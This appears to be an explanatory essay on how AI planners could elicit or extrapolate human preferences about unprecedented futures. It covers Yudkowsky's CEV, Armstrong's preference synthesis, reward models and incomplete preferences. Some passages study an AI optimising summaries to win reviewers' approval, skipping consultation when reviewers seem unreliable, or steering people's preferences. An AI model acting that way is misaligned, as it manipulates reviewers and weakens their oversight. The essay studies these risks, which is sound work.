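The conversation closed a little under a quarter of the distance to 100 for both digital minds and chimpanzees. The third row shows the largest change, but chimpanzees started much closer to the top of the scale, so this doesn't necessarily mean that views about digital minds are easier to shift than views about animals.

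Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. They had just heard an argument for one particular rating when the survey showed them their old answer and invited them to revise it. The researchers compared each group with the people who had discussed the other topic, which controls for the effect of answering twice but not for the pressure of having been argued with about the topic they were rating. The researchers accept that demand effects probably explain some or much of the change, and they planned to question the same people again a month later.

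Participants rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 53.7, little more than half, even though they had just read that digital humans could suffer exactly as much as other people. Like many who refused Nozick's experience machine, they were judging a different case from the one described. Any survey that asks people to assume that an AI is sentient runs the same risk.

### A stable value with an unstable fact

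In this study, people who rated a being's capacity for suffering 10 points higher tended to rate harming it 6.5 points worse, controlling for perceived intelligence. Those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher tended to rate harming it only 1.2 points worse. This is what one would expect if people already believed that suffering matters and disagreed mainly about which beings can suffer.

The conversations also raised the suffering rating of digital humans by 10 points. If the link between the two ratings is causal, this should have raised the harm rating by about 6.5 points, half of the actual rise. But a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, attributed only 0.6 points of the rise to the change in perceived suffering. If that estimate is right, nearly all the rise came from something else, such as a change in values, other arguments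 or a wish to please.

That figure may not be reliable. For chimpanzees, the same analysis attributed a 5.9-point rise in the harm rating to perceived suffering, but the rating rose by only 3.7 points in total. An indirect effect can exceed the total if another effect works in the opposite direction, but the two estimates would fit the other results much better if they were swapped. As published, the mediation analysis gives the stable-value reading little support, less than the regression does.

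Dreksler and colleagues asked the public how strongly they supported protecting the welfare of AI and other entities, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Average support was −0.58 for AI without subjective experience and 0.10 for AI with it, so experience matters to people. But support was 1.61 for animals, 1.59 for the environment, and 0.24 for corporations. If the capacity to suffer were all that counted, sentient AI should have come close to animals and well ahead of corporations.

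Perhaps people did not fully accept the premise, as in the study of digital humans. But they may also value things for reasons unrelated to suffering, since a river cannot suffer either. In the survey, the public rated self-awareness and emotions as contributing slightly more to moral consideration than the capacity for good and bad experiences, with free will close behind. Intelligence and the capacity for motivation and action scored clearly lower. People who hold all these standards can usually apply them together, because a healthy adult human meets every one. But a digital mind might be self-aware and feel no pain, and they would then have to decide how much each standard counts.

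Many people probably have a defined preference against causing suffering for no reason, and it extends to any being they believe can suffer. They seem much less settled on how much an AI's suffering matters compared with an animal's or a human's, and on whether autonomy matters in an AI that cannot suffer. Better evidence that digital residents feel pain could lead the woman to rule out a city that tortures them, but she still would not know how to weigh a small benefit for a million digital residents against a larger one for a thousand humans.

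Views on politics depend even more on what people imagine. The public leaned slightly towards legally protecting sentient AI from harm and caring for it as people care for pets, but leaned against giving it autonomy or political rights such as the vote. People agreed far more strongly that such an AI should be accountable for its actions. Respondents were probably picturing a few machines in a country that humans run. In the example city, refusing votes to digital minds would leave the human minority in charge of everyone else. Some respondents might think the refusal unjust, while others might insist on it because they fear that forty copies of one man would vote alike.

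## What people would prefer after ideal reflection

An extrapolated preference is what a person would prefer after an idealised process of learning and reflection. Someone who pictures a few robots in a country run by humans may want to deny them the vote, then change her mind when she realises that most residents of the example city are digital minds. So it may seem better for the planners to act on people's extrapolated preferences than on what they say today. If the woman who cannot rank the city has such a preference about it, the planners might use it to fill the gap in her ranking.

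### A better-informed self

Philosophers first developed this idea in theories of value. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Later philosophers replaced the observer with an improved version of the person herself. Richard Brandt held in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to want it after becoming as fully acquainted with it as imagination allows.

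In 1986, Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants milk, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed self would want the uninformed self to want, because the two can need different things. For example, a woman who knew everything about a city would have no use for a tour of it, but she might advise her uninformed self to take one.

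The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of such theories have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be. Lonnie already wants to feel better, and information corrects his belief about how to do so. The woman may have no ranking, and idealization would then have to produce one, which is much harder.

### Trouble with full information

David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed in the way these theories require. The informed self would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Sobel's example was an Amish person who is unaware of the alternatives. Similarly, while the woman still remembers growing up as the only one of her, she could not find out how life feels to someone who has always been one of forty copies. If she forgot her own life first, she would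 have to remember it again to compare the two.

J. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that people can represent the same facts vividly in words, pictures or diagrams, and that each may move them differently. A film of forty copies sharing a birthday dinner and a chart of their votes might both be accurate, yet one could attract the woman and the other frighten her. Requiring her to consider the facts vividly doesn't determine which she should see, or for how long.

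Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed could change a person's character, so it is unclear why the informed self's wishes should have authority over the actual one. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a more extreme case, in which "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can explain the appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness, and he thinks the patterns probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith wonders whether there is any fact about who is right.

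In 2005, David Enoch asked why we should appeal to idealized preferences instead of actual ones. We trust people to tell the time when they have good eyesight and a working clock, because under those conditions their answers match the actual time. But if something is valuable only because an idealized person would want it, her wants have nothing independent to match, so the choice of ideal conditions looks arbitrary. Sobel replied in 2009 that a desire is for a particular option, and a person with a false picture of that option has not yet formed an attitude to the real one. This is a good reason to correct her beliefs, but it does not explain why her ideal self should be calm or more empathetic than she is now.

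### Distance, spread and muddle

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for using extrapolated preferences to guide an AI. Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their volition.

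Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Yudkowsky admits that Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and that Fred's answer would probably differ across his possible futures. Yet some of Fred's present wishes already apply. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips.

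Yudkowsky describes the difficulties using three quantities, which he calls ad hoc:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now. She would readily agree with a short-distance wish, need long education and argument to see the point of a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.
- **Spread** is how far the result is unpredictable or random. The woman's wish about copying has high spread if she could easily come to love it or loathe it.
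- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone who would not want a banana if she got one, but would complain if she didn't, is muddled about bananas.

Galaxy Joe's wish is therefore a long-distance one. Yudkowsky thought people's distant future selves should have much more power to stop things than to start them. If those selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, that might justify stopping anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes, but not making people fill their lives with them. Later in the essay, he decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting instructions because they could make those instructions too hard to improve.

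His proposal does not guarantee an answer to every question. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle are too great, it should leave the problem pending, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the AI to what most people would predictably agree on after extrapolation. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to become paperclips, but that would leave most questions about the example city open.

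In a discussion titled *CEV*, one reader argued that agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate, and suggested first finding what humanity agrees on and then extrapolating it. This could give a different result, because an agreement reached today might settle questions on which extrapolated people would have split. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions of volition might also lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, and he was willing to accept this if all the results were good to live in.

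### Adding up partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong published a more detailed method in 2019. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as leaving most of the work of inferring human preferences to the AI, while people supply the right assumptions. The method starts from partial preferences, in which a person mentally compares two situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich and being poor. These preferences exist in the person's thinking, so Armstrong does not infer them from choices alone.

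Nobody has ready-made partial preferences about everything, so the AI would ask short hypothetical questions. Armstrong warns that a question can itself create a preference, and he therefore allows only questions that disturb the person's state of mind as little as possible. The AI would group similar preferences and extend each to all possible worlds, though only in the respect it concerns. It would then put them on a common scale and add them up:

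U(x) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(x)

Here *uᵢ(x)* is how well world *x* satisfies the *i*th preference, and *wᵢ* is that preference's weight. People's preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, can raise or lower the weights. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent and suggests there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

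The sum gives a ranking even when the preferences conflict. Suppose the woman wants people not to die of old age, with a weight of 3, and wants nobody to control more than one vote, with a weight of 2. The city scores 1 on the first and −1 on the second, and the present world scores 0 on both. The city's total is 3 − 2 = 1, so it ranks higher. But Armstrong also recommends giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people's concepts may break down there. Living for a thousand years is surely extreme, and if the AI halves the weight on not dying of old age, the city's total falls to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the present world ranks higher. Her attitudes might not determine how large the reduction should be.

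Armstrong accepts that the method leaves many such choices open, and hopes that they won't matter much as long as every version avoids disaster. He also accepts that treating features of people's mental models as their preferences is an assumption that no fact about the world forces us to make. One reader concluded that once designers have chosen a model of a person and a procedure for learning her values, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong preferred to say that people have no consistent preferences, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. But if several equally good approximations rank the city differently, it is hard to say what they are approximating.

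### The order of the arguments

These proposals all face the same dilemma. If the woman's present attitudes determine where reflection will lead, then working out the result is a discovery, even if it takes an AI years. If they don't, the procedure determines the result, and extrapolation is a longer, better-informed form of elicitation.

A small example shows how the procedure could produce a preference. Suppose the woman starts by valuing the city at 0, and each argument she hears moves her evaluation halfway towards the value that argument supports. An argument about the end of ageing supports a value of +8, and one about copies who all vote alike supports a value of −4. She is comparing the city with an alternative worth 1, and neither argument affects that value.

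| Order of arguments | Value after the first | Value after the second | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, then −4 | 4 | 0 | The alternative |
| −4, then +8 | −2 | 3 | The city |

Suppose a person could reflect in two different ways, with the same starting point and the same arguments, and end up with opposite preferences. An AI could predict both results perfectly and still not know from those predictions which one is her real preference.

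If she keeps alternating between the arguments, her evaluation soon swings between about 4 after the hopeful one and about 0 after the gloomy one, so her preference depends on when she stops. The longer she reflects, the less her conclusion depends on her original view. If she had started at 10 instead of 0, the difference would halve with each argument and be less than 0.01 after ten.

A defender of extrapolation might answer that an ideal thinker would give every argument the same weight, whatever the order. If her starting view also counts as one argument, the city is worth the average of 0, 8 and −4, or about 1.3, which is more than the alternative in either order. But if her starting view counts as much as four arguments, the average is about 0.7, which is less than the alternative. So even when order has no effect, the result depends on how far arguments should move her, and facts about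 the city can't determine that.

Her attitudes might, since people have views about how to think. She may trust calm reflection more than excitement, or want to hear both sides before deciding. Carlsmith points out that these attitudes can conflict just as her views about the city do, and that it is not obvious why they should overrule her other attitudes. If one way of reflecting led her to give up something she treasured, she could reasonably conclude that this way of reflecting was flawed.

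She could instead use the procedure that her idealized self would choose, but she would first need to know which procedure produces that self. That self's approval of the procedure is weak evidence that the procedure is good. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing, because he would believe it had shown him the truth.

### Whether reflection would converge

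Real reflection may depend less on the order of arguments than it does in the example. People can remember earlier arguments, notice that the last one is influencing them too much, and correct for it. If the woman reached the same view after reflecting in many different ways, this would be good evidence that her attitudes had determined it, unless those ways of reflecting all pushed her in the same direction.

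In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill doubt that people would converge on one view of what is best, even with the help of superintelligent advisers. They think today's agreement is weak evidence of future convergence because it is mostly about goods such as health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful whatever a person ultimately wants. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

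Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument concerns "free parameters", the details of an ethical view that nothing seems to fix. Two people who both wanted to maximize pleasure would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple principles, and how far a person is willing to move from her present views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people's beliefs would be more likely to converge if there were objective moral facts, but that people might then be less motivated to act on them.

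The walking comparison assumes that people set off in different directions at least partly by chance. If good arguments draw everyone towards the same conclusion, longer reflection will bring people closer together. The argument from free parameters is stronger, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking only whether people would agree on a nearly ideal future, which they think is a small target. People could disagree forever about the ideal future and still agree on whether the example city is better than the present world.

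Agreement between people also wouldn't show that each had a defined preference. In the earlier example, suppose two people start at 10 and −10 and hear the same five arguments in the same order. The gap between them shrinks from 20 to about 0.6, but a different order might have brought them both to a different view. If one AI system guided everybody's reflection, it could produce near-unanimity about its own plan this way. A better test would take one person through several routes, with different advisers and different orders of argument. The essay suggests that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. These simulations could at least show how much a person's conclusions varied.

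### Keeping what every route agrees on

If different routes of reflection lead to different rankings, the AI could rank one world above another only when every route does. In the example, the city is worth 0 or 3 depending on the order of the arguments, so it ranks below an alternative worth 5 and above one worth −2, but is unranked against the alternative worth 1. A set of utility functions can be used the same way, ranking one option above another only if every function gives it a higher value.

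The rule works for Fred, whose possible future selves would presumably all reject a solar system full of paperclips. Carlsmith likewise doubts that many of his own idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things. The woman can expect to keep her objection to a city that tortures its residents after almost any reasonable route of reflection.

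But someone has to decide which routes to include. If a third argument has a verdict of −12 and she hears it last, her evaluation of the city falls to −6 or −4.5, and the alternative worth −2 is no longer worse on every route. If the AI allows brainwashing, almost no comparison will hold on every route, because some route will lead to any conclusion. The planners could ask her which routes she considers legitimate, but she might want to reflect on that too. Carlsmith describes this regress. Even if ten copies of him spent a thousand years checking each step, he could still ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years.

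Routes in which an AI lies to the woman are easier to exclude, because the reason for correcting her beliefs about the city also rules out giving her false ones. Cases without lies can be harder. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no false claims or errors in logic, would turn him into an egoist. After reading it, he would think it had opened his eyes. Before reading it, he has some reason to see it as a danger, and more information about the novel does not settle whether reading it would count as learning.

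### Deciding along the way

Carlsmith concludes that a person can't try forever to match the self she would become, because at some point she has to choose what to care about. His idealized selves can still advise him, and he is free to trust some more than others. When a friend worried that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. Yudkowsky made a similar concession in 2004. He doubted that there was one grand theory of what matters for people to find, so they would have to find the answer "by making the decision".

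If they are right, the woman's conclusion could deserve respect even though it was not already present in her attitudes. Suppose she studies the city for a year, talks to people who love and hate the idea, and then commits herself to it. She would be partly the author of that preference, unlike someone who agreed because the arguments happened to come in a favourable order. But the preference would not exist until she made the commitment, so an AI could not have acted on it a year earlier by predicting it, especially if she might as easily have committed herself to the present world.

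One argument for relying on extrapolation anyway is that it seems to carry no risk. If the routes converge, the woman gains by following them, and if they don't, no outcome is better supported than any other. A reader of Carlsmith's essay answered that this holds only for people with few convictions. Someone with firm values has something to lose by giving them up for the conclusions of a procedure she has little reason to trust. The woman might therefore use extrapolation to decide how many parks the city should have, but refuse to use it to reconsider her view of torture.

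### Gaps that reflection can fill

Extrapolation works best when the woman can't evaluate the city because she is ignorant of the facts. An AI can then correct her beliefs about it, much as Yudkowsky corrects Fred's about the boxes. Extrapolation can also help when she hasn't seen what her own views imply. For example, she may think that anyone who can suffer deserves protection and that digital residents can suffer, but never have connected the two.

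Reflection is less reliable when a person lacks relevant experience. Imagining life among copies in detail might show her that she would hate it for reasons she already accepts, but it can't fully replace living there.

Some conflicts between a person's values disappear when she has better information. For example, she may value both a long life and privacy, then learn that she could live for centuries without losing any privacy. Other conflicts, such as one over whether to count the welfare of digital minds, can remain even when she knows all the facts. She can then work out how much weight to give each value if she already has a view that implies an answer, and otherwise she has to choose.

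If two worlds are on a par or incomparable, there is no ranking for reflection to find, and an ideal version of the woman would report that neither world was better. A procedure that always produces a single utility function, as Armstrong's does, would hide that answer. When words are vague, people have to decide how to use them, and reflection can inform that decision but not settle it.

When a person's concepts no longer fit the world, problems arise before anyone can extrapolate their preferences. One reader told Armstrong that he valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to extend this to every physical system, because he could not tell which systems contained a mind having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, and said it belonged to an earlier step, in which the AI works out what a person's words refer to. His method handles simpler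 cases by looking at what people associate with a word. Someone who likes "natural" products may mean that they are healthy, traditional and don't pollute, and an AI can look for those qualities in a world where nothing is natural. In a city of copies, though, the things the woman associates with "my daughter" might no longer belong to one person. Forty residents could all remember being the child she raised, and she would have to work out how she felt about each of them before anyone could extrapolate those feelings.

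## What a reviewer's approval of an unprecedented plan shows

The planners still need a decision from the people they consult, including those whose feelings about copies nobody can yet extrapolate. In 2023, the engineer Eric Drexler described the open agency model, a way of organising AI for such decisions. Some AI systems propose plans, others look for flaws in them, and people choose. Since people can read only a few plans carefully, developers can also train a model on reviewers' past judgments and use it to score the rest. Either way, the design depends on what the reviewers' approval means.

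### Five people who say yes

Suppose five reviewers approve the example plan:

- The first has long wanted an end to ageing, has read the rules on copying and voting, and would give the same answer to any fair version of the question.
- The second thinks that the plan limits copying, which it does not.
- The third is torn over whether the welfare of digital minds counts, and today she leans towards counting it.
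- The fourth reads "resident" as a person with one body and one vote, because she has no concept that fits a man with forty copies.
- The fifth had no view until she read a summary that began with the end of ageing.

All five reviewers gave their approval, but only the first reported a ranking she already held. The second would probably change her answer if she learned of her mistake, and the third might change hers next week. The fourth approved a city that nobody had proposed. The fifth may keep her new preference for years, but she might have formed the opposite one if her summary had begun with the forty votes.

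The system that writes the summaries can make this worse. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish an assistant that proposes whatever would be best for a person from one that proposes whatever she is most likely to approve. Their model treats people's mistakes as random, but real mistakes often depend on wording. If a system writes a hundred summaries of one plan and submits the one most likely to be approved, it will tend to find the wording that persuades reviewers like the fifth.

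### When an AI has reason to ask

Benavoli and colleagues study a simple form of plan review, building on earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. An AI can carry out its proposal, drop it, or submit it to a person, who approves it or switches the AI off. The AI's only aim is to satisfy her preferences, which it must learn from her choices.

Suppose the AI thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the reviewer, where leaving the world as it is counts as 0. Carrying out the plan without asking her is worth 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, asking her is worth 5, because she approves the good version and rejects the bad one. If she judges correctly with probability *p*, asking is worth 8*p* − 3, which is better than acting alone only when *p* is above 0.625. An AI therefore has less reason to consult someone whose answers look unreliable, so it matters whether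 inconsistent answers are mistakes.

### Forced comparisons

Developers of language models usually collect preferences by having the model write two answers and asking a person to pick the better one. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these picks, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption about how people pick. For two options it amounts to:

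P(A chosen over B) = exp(β·U(A)) / [exp(β·U(A)) + exp(β·U(B))]

*U* is the person's utility function, and β measures how reliably she picks the option with the higher utility. The formula treats every inconsistency as random error around a complete ranking.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a person with an incomplete ranking will be inconsistent for a different reason. They suppose that she has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the amounts by which option *x* beats option *y* on the two functions, the chance that she picks *x* is roughly:

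P(x over y) ≈ Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

Here *t* is the average weight on the first function, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve.

The woman who scored the present world 5 and 5 and the example plan 9 and 3 has *d*₁ = 4 and *d*₂ = −2. If her weight on the first column averages 0.4 and varies by about 0.1, she will approve the plan about 75% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues regard her as fully rational, because each of her answers follows a weighting she accepts and she never picks an option that is worse in both columns. An observer, however, would think she prefers the plan and sometimes makes mistakes. Forcing her to answer therefore makes her look less reliable than she is, which gives the AI less reason to consult her. In 1,000 simulated games with noisy choices, an AI that kept only a single best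 estimate of the person's utilities never submitted its proposal to that person.

The varying weight is an assumption, and nobody can observe it directly. But it fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that people were less consistent when they had to choose.

An observer with enough data could also tell the woman from someone who makes mistakes. By the same calculation, she would approve the improved plan, with the park, about 93% of the time. If a single utility function explained both figures, she should pick the improved plan over the original a little over 80% of the time. But she would always pick it, because it is better in both columns. An observer could not make this comparison for someone who judges each pair only once.

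Allowing ties does not solve the problem. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, let them declare a tie, and its rankings counted this as half a win for each side, which treats a tie as indifference. If the woman declared a tie between the plan and the present world, a model would score them equally, which would imply that adding the park makes the plan better than the present. She has never accepted that.

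### A score for every plan

A learned evaluator scores any plan it receives. Suppose reviewers have compared hundreds of ordinary town plans, and the evaluator has learned to add 0.2 points for each extra year of healthy life. Under the same rule, a city that adds 900 years would gain 180 points, enough to outweigh any loss of privacy the reviewers had considered. A neural network might not follow a straight line that far, but it would still produce a score that looks just like its scores for towns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that reward models learned in one context will be a good guide in others.

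Benavoli and colleagues recommend models that estimate their own uncertainty. Such a model would give the city a wide range of possible scores because its training data included nothing similar, and this would be a useful warning. But the range measures uncertainty about what the score is, on the assumption that one exists. If developers then collected ten thousand forced answers about the city, the range would narrow, even if most respondents had made up their minds on the spot.

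The evaluator can also misread answers that come from ignorance. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees fail when the AI and the person have different beliefs about the world. If the AI knows that copying is unlimited and assumes the second reviewer knows it too, it will conclude that she likes unlimited copying.

### Recording reasons

A preference for one town over another does not show what the person cares about. One reviewer might favour a town with a clinic because fewer people would die there, and another because it would employ nurses. Although they prefer the same town, they might disagree completely about the example city.

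Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs the standards against one another as far as she is willing to, and then chooses. The second step can leave some options unranked. An evaluator built this way would output that the plan is better than the present world if digital minds count and worse if they don't. This would record the third reviewer's position much better than a single score. It would help less with the fourth reviewer's position, because if one of her standards is political equality, someone has to decide how it applies to forty copies before using it to rank anything.

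They also argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and agreed on by everyone with a stake, rather than anyone's preferences. Medicine has such standards because doctors, patients and courts have argued about them for a long time. Nobody has had that argument about systems that design cities for digital minds, and most of those with a stake, the digital residents, do not exist yet.

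In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about bare preferences and extend it to written principles. For example, "Be helpful" doesn't determine what to do for a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They want "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values support one another, without dictating which values people should hold.

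Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method records what the person thinks one should pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether the response is kind, rather than a verdict on abortion. Reviewers of the example plan might say they would look at whether residents can leave, or whether anyone is at the mercy of an owner. These criteria apply to copies however one counts them, so they may carry over to the city better than a verdict on a town would. A criterion such as "everyone has an equal say" would not, because applying it requires deciding how to count copies.

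An interviewer can also suggest the values it then records. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in systems that rely on written values, where it can be hard to distinguish what users would have said unprompted from options they merely accepted. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

An AI that must rank every outcome could steer people towards one they have no preference about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give careers and forms of society as examples. When preferences change because people learn something, they think an AI can reasonably aim at what a better-informed person would want. They see no such answer when people adapt to their circumstances. Edelman and colleagues would accept a change as an improvement if, from the person's own point of view, the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one.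 This test is sensible while her point of view remains her own, but a manipulated person may also think she has corrected an error.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat questioning itself as something that alters preferences. In their model, the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs all change together, and each change depends both on what the AI does and on how it presents things. They propose five limits on the AI:

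- It should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments.
- She should still endorse the outcome when she looks back on it.
- It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is of her preferences, the more it should keep her options open.

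The second limit protects only weakly against the example city, since living there may itself make people endorse it. The third limit should catch this, but it depends on the baseline. Participants who discussed something else provide a baseline for the conversations in which GPT-4o raised ratings of digital humans. A whole city has no obvious equivalent, because staying in the present world shapes people too. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the size of each limit.

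The fifth limit is the most useful for an unprecedented plan. It favours starting with one district that people can leave and building a city later. But some steps close off options even on a small scale, such as copying people, because undoing it would mean deleting a resident.

Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might have. They expect this rule would often recommend doing nothing. It would block the city in the woman's case, because her second column ranks the plan below the present world.

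### What reviewers can still judge

None of this is a reason to stop asking reviewers. Without them, the AI's developers would decide based on their own preferences, and they know no more about life among copies than anyone else.

Many parts of the plan are also ordinary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of a single score for narrow decisions, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Setting the opening hours of the city's clinics is probably such a decision. Reviewers also have firm views about clear harms, such as a rule that lets an owner torture copies, and they may notice plain mistakes, such as a missing limit on copying.

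The planners could therefore ask about parts of the plan and let reviewers veto it for serious harms. But reviewers could approve every part without approving the whole, as Karnofsky's reaction to *Walden Two* shows.

A veto also needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Benavoli and colleagues recommend that no amount of success at an AI's other goals should outweigh its duty to shut down on command, which is what "non-Archimedean" refers to in their title. They point out that vaguer rules are harder to treat this way, because a literal ban on killing might forbid driving a car. Similarly, a ban on any risk of abusing a copy would rule out every city that contains copies. Reviewers may agree that torture is intolerable but have no settled view of how small the risk of it must be.

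### Answers that leave gaps visible

The simplest change is to let reviewers choose both options when neither is better. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utility functions who answered this way. Their model recovered both functions from 100 of her choices, apart from differences of scale that would not affect what she chose. The simulated person followed her rule perfectly, which real reviewers won't. Real reviewers might also choose both because the difference is too small for them to notice. The researchers model that case separately, but a reviewer's choice of both options does not show which reason she had.

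Researchers have done more to test letting people abstain, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants used the option sparingly. But some people who abstain have a view. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments in household surveys, in which people who put in little effort were especially likely to choose "no opinion". Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. Reviewers of a long and difficult plan may also abstain to save effort, so it would help to ask those who abstain why.

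The woman could also give a range, saying that the plan is between 2 points worse than the present world and 4 points better. Her range for the plan with the park would run from 1.5 points worse to 4.5 better. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't show that she always prefers the plan with the park.

Conditional verdicts avoid this loss. She could approve the plan on condition that the welfare of digital minds counts, and prefer the park whether or not it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention conditional preference networks, which record which features each preference depends on. Without such a shortcut, the work grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 versions of the city. Reviewers can set conditions only on things that occur to them. The fourth reviewer could not have made her approval depend on how copies vote, because she did not know the question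 existed.

There is little evidence on how any of these answers work for whole worlds, and all of them can leave the planners without a decision. In the model by Benavoli and colleagues, the person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, so abstaining has the same effect as saying no. This rule is cautious for an unbuilt city, but if the planners built the city first and asked afterwards, the same abstentions would keep it.
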